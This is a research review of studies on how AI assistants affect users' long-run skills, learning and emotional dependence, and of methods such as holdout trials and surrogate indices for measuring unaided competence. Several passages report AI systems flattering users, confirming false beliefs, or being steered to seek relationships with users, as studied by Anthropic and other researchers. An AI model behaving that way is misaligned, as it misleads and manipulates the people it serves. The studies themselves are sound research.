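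Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to make students do worse under supervision and better without it. The improvement without supervision is good evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests. It is weaker evidence about why they did worse under supervision. The retention records begin in 2020, so all the data from before ChatGPT come from during or soon after the pandemic. If school closures did lasting damage to students' work on word problems, later students would have done worse under supervision whether or not they used AI, and could still have cheated on unsupervised tests. The data show no such trend before ChatGPT, but nine quarters of sparse data could easily miss one.

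Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that the study times and placement results come from different groups of students, so they cannot link a student's shortcuts to her later mistakes. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform, and the fifth interned there.

The eleven quarters also measure calendar time, not how long any student used AI. New students arrive all the time, so a widening gap probably means that more of them were using AI, or using it more. It does not mean that each student's knowledge shrank for almost three years. The fall looks like learning that students missed, which is consistent with the experiment in Turkish schools.

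David Strömberg and colleagues (2026) came closer to following individuals. According to Trattner, they used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students and estimated that students who adopted AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams, and also did worse in entrance exams. They compared students who started using AI at different times. If students turned to AI because they were already falling behind, the estimates could include a decline that AI didn't cause.

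### A month of checking the news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed any items the chatbot got wrong, so its advice was reliable.

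People's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot. When tested on new items immediately afterwards, they did worse with each session, and by week four their accuracy was 15.3 points lower than at the start. Almost all of the decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones.

But Rani and colleagues also tested people at the start of each session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. These scores were 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. They are a better measure of lasting skill, because tiredness or a habit of waiting for the chatbot could lower scores in the last minutes of a 40-minute session. They give only weak evidence that people got worse at spotting fake news, and no evidence that they got better.

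Trattner points out that the study had no group without AI, so the researchers cannot tell whether people would have declined anyway, for example out of boredom. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited remained in the analysis.

Trattner also describes a trial in which he and his colleagues randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise judging ten health claims in one of three ways. Some saw the AI's verdict first, some had to weigh the evidence and commit to a judgement before seeing the verdict, and some practised with sources alone. About eight days later, 474 of them judged sixteen new claims without an AI answer. People who had committed to a judgement first did no better than those who had seen the verdict at once, and the estimate slightly favoured seeing the verdict first (odds ratio 0.79, 95% CI 0.62 to 1.00). The two groups also got different amounts of feedback, which may have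 affected the result, but the trial doesn't support assuming that users learn more when they have to think before seeing an answer.

### Emotional dependence in month-long trials

Researchers have studied dependence mostly in people who use chatbots for company or personal conversation. In the best-known trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with others.

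People usually quote that last finding, but the trial cannot establish its cause. Fang and colleagues assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to ChatGPT for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of use made people more dependent than they would otherwise have been.

In trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People were most attracted to moderately relationship-seeking versions, but a month of use brought no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. They also reported that people's enjoyment and attachment diverged over time. That pattern resembles the unwilling addict's position more than a count of hours does. Because the researchers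 assigned the model's behaviour at random, they can attribute differences between groups to it.

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) exposed people to a sycophantic assistant over three weeks and measured how participants saw their relationships, according to Mitchell and colleagues. The study addresses a plausible harm of flattery, which is that friends may seem less agreeable by comparison, but it doesn't measure whether users can manage without the assistant.

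Mitchell and colleagues list weaknesses that such trials share. Some participants drop out, and those who stay know that researchers are reading their conversations. Participants also have to use the chatbot on a schedule, so researchers can't tell whether they could stop. None of these trials followed people who rely on AI without being emotionally attached to it, such as a worker who feels unable to write a report without it.

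### Warning signs in conversations with Claude

In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude by their potential to disempower users, meaning to distort their beliefs or values or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential to lead users to act against their values in about one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common. The classifier also found severe signs of reliance or dependency in about one conversation in 2,500, for example when someone seemed unable to get through the day without Claude.

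These rates are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people are affected. A user who asks Claude to decide everything for her might appear once or fifty times in a month, and a single transcript rarely shows how often. The researchers measured potential harm and could seldom confirm what the user did afterwards. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the model, its users or the people who leave feedback had changed.

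Users rated potentially disempowering conversations higher than others. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on the advice and regretted it, but stayed high when Claude had confirmed a user's false belief. A developer who trained on those ratings alone would reward some of the conversations that concern these researchers most. A grader who reads the transcript could catch many of these conversations, much as OpenAI's graders catch flattery.

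### Whether experienced users become more skilled

Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026) reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 10% higher than newer users. A language model judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the difference persisted when Anthropic compared people doing similar tasks in the same countries. This pattern is consistent with people learning by experience.

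Selection can produce the same figure. In an invented example, half of all new users succeed in 90% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, an average of 70%. Over six months, a fifth of the stronger users and three-fifths of the weaker ones give up. Those who remain succeed in about 77% of their conversations, roughly 10% more than the original group, although nobody has improved. People who signed up early may also have been more technically skilled from the start. Anthropic's controls for task and country would not remove either difference. Following the same people from their first conversation would avoid both problems, though the models they used would have improved in the meantime.

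OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, grouped users by when they joined and found that a shift towards non-work messages came mainly from existing users changing their habits. The study did not measure users' skills. In OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025), three-quarters of surveyed workers said they could now do tasks that they could not do before. They were judging their own performance with AI assistance.

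The best evidence that people keep what they learn comes from a customer-support company. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents as the company introduced an AI that suggested replies. Agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the system broke down, agents who had used it for a while still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had absorbed some of its advice. The outages are a reasonably fair test because nobody planned them around particular agents.

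This assistant suggested replies modelled on what the company's best agents wrote. Agents read the suggestions and decided what to send dozens of times a day, so they regularly saw good examples of the work they had to do. An office worker who pastes in a formula without reading it would probably retain less.

A few studies in medicine have similar findings. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later examinations than those who trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster,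 while those who found few did not. Some of them would have improved over three years even without AI.

### Which effects have long-run evidence

The long-run evidence is strongest for foregone learning. The American platform and Chinese school records cover years, and both show an effect in the same direction as the short experiments that removed the assistant. Students in these records were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the size of the learning loss over a whole course of study remains uncertain. The evidence also comes from students whose teachers wanted them to practise, so it is less informative about adults who never meant to learn.

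The Polish study is the only one here to report a substantial decline in experienced professionals' skills, and the Norwegian trial did not find one. Both concern software that marks images. None of the researchers tested experienced workers' unaided skill before and after a year with a general-purpose assistant, so there is no long-run evidence on whether using ChatGPT or Claude causes skills to atrophy.

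Trials of dependence last about a month and mainly measure emotional attachment. None tested whether people who rely on an assistant for work could stop. Evidence that users' competence grows comes from outages of an assistant used by support agents, which is a good result but from one workplace. The companies that run the largest assistants have records of hundreds of millions of people over several years, but their published findings on experienced users measure success only while those users have the assistant.

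## Measuring what users can do without the assistant

Even a company with years of usage records cannot read unaided competence off them. Suppose a user can do a share $\theta$ of her tasks alone, and the assistant rescues a share $h$ of those she would have got wrong. With the assistant, her success rate is

$$\theta + (1-\theta)h$$

In a hypothetical example, a user who can do 90% of her tasks alone, and half of the rest with the assistant's help, succeeds 95% of the time. Her success rate is the same if she can do only 50% alone and 90% of the rest with help. The logs record only the overall rate, so if she went from the first case to the second over a year while the developer improved the assistant, her record would stay flat.

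### What an assistant's logs leave out

A developer can estimate how much a new model adds by running it on old requests and comparing the answers. But people ask for different things once a model improves, so the comparison only roughly separates the user's progress from the model's.

Logs also omit what users do outside the product, whether by hand, with a colleague or with a rival assistant. The averages leave out people who have stopped using the product, and those people are rarely typical users.

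Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't isolate AI's effect on skill, because the two groups differ from the start. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that researchers trained a model to recognise AI-written code and found it in 37% of less experienced programmers' code and 27% of experienced programmers' code. Heavy users would therefore look less skilled than light users even if AI had no effect on anyone's skill.

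Other signals in the logs are weaker evidence of skill than one might expect. For example, how often programmers accept a tool's code suggestions may not distinguish experts from novices. In the field experiment described in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, senior programmers used the tool less than junior ones but accepted its suggestions at the same rate.

The mix of people using a product also changes over time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines the practice records of competitive programmers and finds that newer cohorts practise in a style that resembles AI-assisted work. The difference came from who joined rather than from established members taking up AI. A yearly average over all members would show a change in habits that few individual members had made.

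### The stock–formation gap

Fan calls the general problem the stock–formation gap. Usage records capture people applying skills they already have (the stock) much better than people acquiring new ones (formation). The distinction applies to a person in a particular field, so an experienced engineer learning a new library is in formation for that library. If $K_0$ and $K_1$ are her unaided capability before and after a period of use, the quantity to measure is $\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$, but the logs record only the immediate output, $Y$.

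To see whose work the records cover, Fan combined Anthropic's public usage data with the education requirements of 670 US occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12 to 13% in occupations requiring at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those requiring little preparation. These figures describe occupations rather than individual users, so an accountant using Claude to learn programming could appear in such data as a skilled professional at work.

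Fan sorts the existing evidence into three tiers according to what the researchers assigned at random. The top tier contains experiments that randomised the kind of help, such as the Turkish school trial with its plain and hint-giving tutors. In the middle tier, researchers randomised access to AI and participants chose how to use it, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and at Middlebury. The bottom tier contains usage records and platform data without random assignment, including 3.2 million records from the ALEKS mathematics platform. Fan concludes that the studies able to identify causes are too small and specific to generalise from, and that most of the large datasets don't measure learning. The evidence therefore doesn't support claims of harm or benefit across the whole population.

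The tiers rank studies by how well they show whether learning depends on who does the thinking, not by overall quality. A developer who wants to know what happens when people receive a particular assistant and use it however they like can learn as much from a middle-tier trial as from a top-tier one. Fan found the studies by following citations and running targeted searches, so the map may have gaps.

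### Asking for an answer without help

The most direct approach is to offer users a similar problem to solve alone after the assistant has helped them with, say, a formula. Cruces and colleagues did something like this with paid follow-up questions, including one about a chart and one about a fact from the task. A product would need new problems, so that users couldn't solve them just by remembering the assistant's answer.

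OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, with which OpenAI plans to test students in ChatGPT. It includes established tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory that students take before, during and after a period of access. Tests of such general abilities could easily miss the loss of one practical skill, such as writing formulas.

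When the questions are optional, the main bias comes from who answers. Suppose a developer invites a random sample of users, 40% respond, and they get 70% right. The true figure for the whole sample is 28% if everyone who declined would have answered wrong, and 88% if they would all have answered right. Paying users narrows this range by raising the response rate, but it also gives them more reason to paste the question into another assistant. The students on ALEKS who improved only when nobody was watching show how strong that temptation can be.

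Testing also gives users some practice, which changes the ability being measured. Trattner proposes randomly assigning who gets the intermediate questions, so that one group takes only the final test. The difference between the groups then shows how much users learned from the intermediate questions. He also recommends new items for every test, a delay of perhaps one to two weeks, and a clear rule about which resources, such as web search, people may still use.

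Measuring users' average ability requires very few answers from each person. If 10,000 people answer one question each and 70% get it right, the standard error of that average is under half a percentage point. One answer reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it. This helps protect privacy, but it is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to reward the assistant for each user's progress.

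### Estimating skill from what people type

A developer could have a language model estimate users' skill from their messages, without interrupting them. A worker who asks why her conditional sum ignores dates stored as text seems to know more than one who types "total for north in march". She may also notice a wrong answer sooner and describe the error more exactly. These signals are available for every user and easy to collect.

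Their weakness is validity, meaning whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Mitchell and colleagues consider scores from models that estimate people's psychological traits from text to be weak approximations that hold only in a particular context. A terse request may come from an expert in a hurry, and a user who never mentions a difficulty may still have it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the underlying questionnaires lean towards Western populations, and Fan expects classifiers of this kind to misread the effort of multilingual learners and people with disabilities most often.

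The assistant can also distort the score. If a new version explains more, users will pick up its vocabulary and sound more knowledgeable, whether or not they can do the task. A score for one conversation also can't show patterns across conversations. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who refers to depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the second pattern is more worrying. The equivalent for skills is comparing a user who asks about a formula ten times while learning it in one afternoon with one who asks about it in ten separate weeks.

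In a pilot study, Fan used the first verb in each of 2,644 job task descriptions to classify the kind of thinking the task required. Two people who read a sample of 100 descriptions in full agreed well with each other (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with the verb rule (0.49). Fan concludes that researchers should check any classifier against human judgement before using it, and account for its error rate in their results.

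OpenAI's suite relies partly on this kind of scoring. Its classifiers pick out "learning moments" in conversations, and its graders track each student's persistence, engagement and planning over time. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is somewhat cynical about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. The suspicion is reasonable, but outsiders can settle the matter by comparing the scores with supervised exams that OpenAI did not design. OpenAI says extensive validation is under way. Until the results are public, the graders' scores are better treated as guesses about learning than as measurements.

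### Logic puzzles before, during and after AI

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports an experiment in which a team at the University of California, Irvine tested people before and after a period with AI, so readers can check how well assisted work predicts unaided work. Each puzzle gave five clues that determined the order of six objects. Participants had two attempts, and after the first they learned how many objects were in the right place but not which ones. They saw the solution after every puzzle. Some objects had marks associated with particular positions, so an attentive person could get faster with practice.

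Everyone solved puzzles without AI for about eight minutes at the start and did a similar round at the end. For the twenty minutes in between, the team randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. One group of 42 people worked without AI. The other two groups could press a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Each request cost 0.1 points for 43 people and 0.18 points for 39, while a solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Five hints about different objects gave away the whole puzzle for 0.5 or 0.9 points, so even copying the answer left a small profit. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake, but the team didn't tell participants this.

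People asked for help an average of 6.7 times when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. Performance, measured as correctly placed objects per minute, rose between the opening and closing rounds by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order would fit the idea that easy help replaces practice, but the evidence for it is weak. The team used one-sided tests and a lenient threshold (p < 0.10) for both the difference in requests and the difference in improvement between cheap help and none.

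Accuracy in the closing round was about the same in all three groups, but the group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the group with expensive help.

The most useful finding for a developer comes from comparing people who asked the AI for help at least once with people who never did. In the closing round, the 49 who had asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, while the 75 who never asked placed 3.86. The team also predicted each person's closing-round rate from their middle-phase rate. The predictions were too high by 0.22 for those who had asked and too low by 0.15 for those who had not.

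Weighted by group size, these errors almost cancel, as they must when one line is fitted to everyone. The figure of 0.22 therefore understates the difference. Among people who did equally well in the middle phase, those who had used AI placed about 0.37 fewer objects per minute later on than those who had not, or roughly 10% fewer. But participants chose whether to ask, and 33 of the people who never asked could have done so. People who found the puzzles hard may have asked more and would have done worse later anyway.

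To separate ability from luck, the team built a Bayesian model, which combines rough initial assumptions with the data and produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. The model gives person $i$ an ability $\theta_{i1}$ at the start that nobody can observe directly. Her accuracy $A_{i1}$ and the logarithm of her response time $R_{i1}$ are two noisy signs of it:

$$A_{i1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_A + \theta_{i1},\ \sigma_A), \qquad R_{i1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R - \theta_{i1},\ \sigma_R)$$

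Here $\mathcal{N}$ stands for a bell curve with the given centre and spread, so an able person tends to be more accurate and faster. Her ability in the closing round is $\theta_{i3} = \theta_{i1} + \delta_i$, and it produces her closing accuracy and time in the same way. The change $\delta_i$ depends on where she began and on how much of the middle phase she spent thinking for herself:

$$\delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\, \theta_{i1} + \alpha_{\text{solo}}\, \text{Solo}_i,\ \sigma_\delta)$$

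$\text{Solo}_i$ is the fraction of user $i$'s time on a puzzle that came before she asked for help, averaged over puzzles. The fraction is 1 for a puzzle on which she never asked.

Nearly everyone improved, and people with lower initial ability improved more. A larger solo share went with a larger gain ($\alpha_{\text{solo}}$ = 0.125, with a 95% range from 0.002 to 0.246). When the team used the number of requests instead of solo share, it found no relation (0.0004, from −0.122 to 0.124). Someone who asks for three hints after struggling with each puzzle would therefore probably learn more than someone who asks for three hints right away. But the lower end of the range for solo share is close to zero, and keen participants may both think for longer and learn more.

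This kind of model is of limited use to a developer because it estimates ability from the unaided rounds and does not use people's accuracy or speed while they had AI. Without the unaided rounds, it would have the same problem as the logs, where many combinations of $\theta$ and $h$ fit the same success rate. A chat assistant in a separate window also can't record the solo share, because it has no record of how long the user worked before her first message.

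### Bans and outages

People sometimes lose access to an assistant for reasons unrelated to their skill. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Two teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. It subtracted the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected all three. During the ban, Italian output (new projects, changes to code and proposed changes) fell by 6.4%. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT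 returned. More established users showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found nearly the opposite. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days on either side of the ban. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to do any productive work on the site, and the quality of their output rose. Experienced users did slightly worse on routine tasks. In an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they studied some 8,000 professional programmers and reported that Italian output halved for two days and then recovered. Estimates of the ban's effect thus include a large fall, a rise and a moderate fall, depending on the sample, the measure and the number of days.

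It is also unclear how much access people lost. Bonabi and colleagues write that no other general assistant was publicly available at the time, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Bard and Claude remained accessible. Both agree that GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, kept working. To check whether programmers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with the rest. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They treat these figures as similar, and the gap could be chance, but switching would produce a smaller fall in the supported languages. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians turned to tools that bypass national blocks. Bonabi and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they used only the first week, before many people were likely to have started using such tools.

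Even a perfect estimate would measure only the assistant's immediate contribution, which is how much performance drops when it is removed. The estimate is evidence about skill only when combined with a record of how the same people worked before they had the assistant. The outages at the customer-support company were informative because the researchers had that record.

Outages are more frequent than bans, and a developer can study them in much the same way. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, used OpenAI's incident reports to identify 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. She compared trading in each share during an outage with its trading at the same times on the previous five trading days, which removes differences between shares and between times of day. An employer could compare its staff's work in the same way, but it would need records from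 outside the assistant, whose own logs are nearly empty during an outage. Outages tend to be short, so people can leave hard jobs until the service returns.

Huntington-Klein (2026), in *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance*, used the summer drop in ChatGPT activity to identify areas where pupils used it heavily for schoolwork, and found no meaningful effect on average test scores. Gains for some pupils could have offset losses for others in the same area.

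None of these designs detects dependence. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) asked knowledge workers to do without language models and keep a diary. Each time they wanted to use one, they recorded the prompt they would have typed, how hard the task was, how they felt, how stressed they were on a scale from 1 to 5, and how they managed instead. At the end of the day, they listed any tasks they had been unable to finish. Such a diary can distinguish a worker who calmly turns to a manual from one who puts the task off. But the people who would find it hardest to go without an assistant may not volunteer for the study.

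### Linking conversations to grades and work records

Schools and employers already test people without an assistant, at least occasionally. Fan proposes a "bridge study" in which students who use a general assistant for ordinary coursework agree to let researchers link their conversations to their test results. A classifier would label each turn by topic and by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting. The students would take supervised tests on the same topics before the course, right after it and again after a delay, and some of the questions would be new to them.

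A pilot with existing data showed why the tests have to be part of the design. It covered 181 university students whose conversations and course grades were both on record. They scored much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than in supervised exams. But assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the pilot could not establish that AI caused the gap. The group was also too small to compare students who used the assistant in different ways.

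Estonia may provide the first large example. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are running a randomised trial there over several months with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the trial will combine the students' chat logs with standardised measures. OpenAI's *The next phase of education for countries* reports that the company's education product already reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers in the country, so the researchers may find it easier to compare ways of using the assistant than to find students without it.

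OpenAI's earlier trial shows why a longer one is needed. Before their exams, it offered over 300 college students either ChatGPT's study mode, which guides users step by step, or ordinary web resources. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but in neuroscience OpenAI could not detect a difference between the groups. The company itself said that what matters is whether such gains last.

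Work records are harder to use than grades. People usually have the assistant available when they make sales, resolve cases or write code, so linking these records to conversations mostly measures assisted performance. To measure unassisted ability, an employer would have to record some work done without the assistant, for example in a monthly exercise. Employees may also find it hard to refuse consent when the person asking for it decides their pay.

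### Keeping some users on a different assistant

A long-running holdout avoids most of these difficulties. The developer assigns a random group of users to a different assistant, such as one that explains formulas and invites the user to try the next one, and keeps them on it for months. Everyone then takes the same test without help. The comparison is fair because the groups were alike at the start and both can use rival products. Model improvements don't affect it either if the developer updates both assistants at the same time. The difference in scores measures the effect of offering one assistant instead of the other, so it includes the scores of users who leave because they dislike theirs.

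The number of users depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. With $d$ as the difference in standard deviations, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). If 30% of users drop out, the developer has to divide the sample size by 0.7.

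| Difference to detect | Users tested per group | Users recruited per group, with 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 560 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 9,000 |

The largest difference here is the same size as the one Liu and colleagues found in their bigger fractions experiment. Fan advises planning for 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because effects in ordinary use are likely to be smaller than in experiments. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of 0.05 amounts to one point, or one more failure in a hundred unaided tasks. Few users would notice that, but a company with a hundred million users might reasonably care about it.

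If half of the users in the teaching group switch the explanations off, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people. For an effect that would otherwise have been 0.05, that means testing about 25,000 people per group. If no one switches the explanations off, and scores on a baseline test have a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for the baseline scores cuts the requirement for the same effect by almost half, to about 3,200 per group. But the baseline test also gives everyone some practice.

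Assigning whole classes makes small differences harder to detect, because classmates resemble one another. With two groups of 10,000 students, researchers could detect a difference of 0.04 SD if they assigned students individually. If they assigned classes of 25, and a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, the smallest difference they could detect would be about 0.07 SD.

Recruiting more people does not remove the bias that dropout can cause. Suppose the two assistants have the same effect and 30% of users leave each group. Those who leave the ordinary assistant are typical, but those who leave the teaching assistant are 0.2 SD weaker than average, perhaps because weaker users found it tiresome. The remaining users of the teaching assistant will score 0.09 SD higher than those of the ordinary assistant, although they learned nothing extra. That difference is nearly twice the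 smallest effect the largest trial in the table could detect. The developer therefore has to pay people to take the final test even after they have stopped using the product.

Trattner recommends testing whether two assistants are about equally good by deciding in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

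The main drawback is the time required. By the end of a year-long trial, the company may have retired the model used at the start. The trial is still useful if it compares policies that can also be used with later models, such as giving the answer first or asking the user to try first.

### Consent, privacy and withholding help

A holdout that compares two useful assistants is easier to defend than a withdrawal because nobody goes without help. People also want the help. After their experiment, Cruces and colleagues offered the control group a look at the assistant, and 62% accepted. A trial with an unaided group can at least give that group access at the end.

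Taking an assistant away from someone who already relies on it is harder to justify. They may have a deadline or be using it to understand a medical letter. A developer can limit unaided questions to tasks where a mistake is harmless, and let anyone end the exercise at once without penalty. Some people will stop early, and the analysis must still count them in the group they were randomly assigned to. Trattner similarly says that researchers who expose people to false claims should correct those claims promptly when people need the correction, even if that spoils a later test.

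Asking for informed consent can change a study's result, because a user who hears that the study concerns lost skills might start practising. A developer can ask for permission to study learning over a year without saying which version of the assistant each person has. But general terms of service are a poor substitute for asking, especially when the study adds tests or uses records from a school or employer.

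Asking for consent once, at the start, may not be enough either. Someone who consents while asking about spreadsheets may later ask about her divorce. Mitchell and colleagues favour dynamic consent, in which participants can review and change their permission during a study.

Scores showing what people can't do alone are sensitive because an employer could use them to choose whom to dismiss. Fan would keep such data with researchers and away from teachers who give grades, and delete it after a fixed time. She would also let students refuse without academic penalty and forbid using the classifications for high-stakes decisions about individuals.

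Developers can also add random noise to the answers before collecting them, a technique Mitchell and colleagues mention as local differential privacy. For example, the user's device could report whether she got a question right, but flip the result at random one time in four. A single report would then reveal little about her. If 70% of users are right, 60% of the reports will be marked right, and the developer can calculate the true figure from that. Because of the noise, the developer needs between four and five times as many users for the same precision. A developer who wants to reward the assistant for one user's progress can't average out the noise across users, and would need identifiable, repeated test results from that user.

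## Choosing short-run proxies and building a surrogate index

A holdout trial that measures competence after a year gives good evidence, but the developer has to choose between several assistants before it arrives. People who evaluate schools, medicines and job programmes have the same problem. They often measure a proxy, which is something that changes quickly, such as test scores or tumour size, and use it to predict the slow outcome they care about. A surrogate index combines several proxies and the user's characteristics into one prediction.

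### Joining two sets of data

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines data from an experiment with records of earlier users. The developer knows from the experiment who got the new assistant and how their proxies changed over a few weeks, but not how they will do in a year. The earlier records include both the proxies and the outcome a year later, but not which treatment each user received.

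The developer uses the earlier users to estimate the average long-run outcome $Y$ for someone with proxies $s$ and characteristics $x$, such as experience:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x]$$

This function is the surrogate index. The developer calculates it for everyone in the experiment, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated long-run effect. If the index is a weighted sum of the proxies, the estimate is

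$$\hat\tau = \gamma_1\tau_1 + \gamma_2\tau_2 + \dots$$

where $\tau_1$ is the new assistant's effect on the first proxy and $\gamma_1$ is that proxy's weight, which comes from the earlier users.

In an invented example, the outcome is unaided competence after a year, and there are two proxies. One is the user's score on a question she answers alone at the end of a conversation, and the other is the share of her requests that ask for a finished answer. Everything is in standard deviations. Among earlier users, the weights were 0.40 for the score and −0.25 for the share. The new assistant lowers the score by 0.10 and raises the share by 0.20, so the predicted effect is

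$$0.40 \times (-0.10) + (-0.25) \times 0.20 = -0.09$$

### Three assumptions

The prediction is correct only if the developer assigned the assistants to users at random, or adjusted for everything that influenced which user got which assistant.

The new assistant must also affect the outcome only through the proxies, an assumption called surrogacy. Among users with the same proxies and characteristics, competence a year later should not depend on which assistant they had. More proxies make this more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an educational programme that raises wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. An index based only on mathematics scores would miss the wage gains from the other two.

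Finally, the proxies must relate to the outcome in the same way for the earlier users as for people in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They illustrate both this assumption and surrogacy with online advertising. If earlier advertisements were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy the product. A clickbait advertisement may get just as many clicks without making anyone more interested in buying, so clicks no longer predict purchases as they did before.

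A developer can't test surrogacy or comparability with these two data sets, because neither includes anyone whose treatment and long-run outcome are both known.

### A check against nine years of employment records

In the late 1980s, Riverside County, California, offered randomly chosen welfare recipients a programme that encouraged them to take any job they could find. Over nine years, it raised their average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set these long-run results aside and tried to predict them with an index built from data on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites.

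With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index gave an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's early benefits faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7. This interval was narrow and far below the true effect because it accounted for sampling error but not for the index missing most of the effect.

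Athey and colleagues had the long-run results, so they could test the assumptions. With proxies from one quarter, people in the programme still did 5.2 points better than others with the same proxies, which means much of the effect did not pass through the index. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The comparability assumption held up less well. Even with six quarters, people in Riverside differed from similar people at the other sites by about one point, more than chance would explain. The estimate was still close to the actual long-run effect.

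The estimate's precision depends on the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

### When the prediction has the wrong sign

A surrogate paradox occurs when a short-run measure gives the wrong sign for the long-run effect. This can happen in the example above if the new assistant's quick answers free up time that users spend on harder problems by themselves. Neither proxy measures that work. If the extra work raises competence by 0.12, the true effect is +0.03 rather than −0.09, and a developer who trusted the index would reject an assistant that helps people.

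The opposite error is just as easy to make. An assistant that explains things well might have a predicted effect of +0.09, but if it is so pleasant to use that people stop practising between conversations, which reduces the effect by 0.12, its true effect is −0.03.

A surrogate paradox can occur without an unmeasured path. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes a streaming service that makes a change that strongly increases viewing among subscribers unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among those likely to cancel. Average viewing and cancellations both go up.

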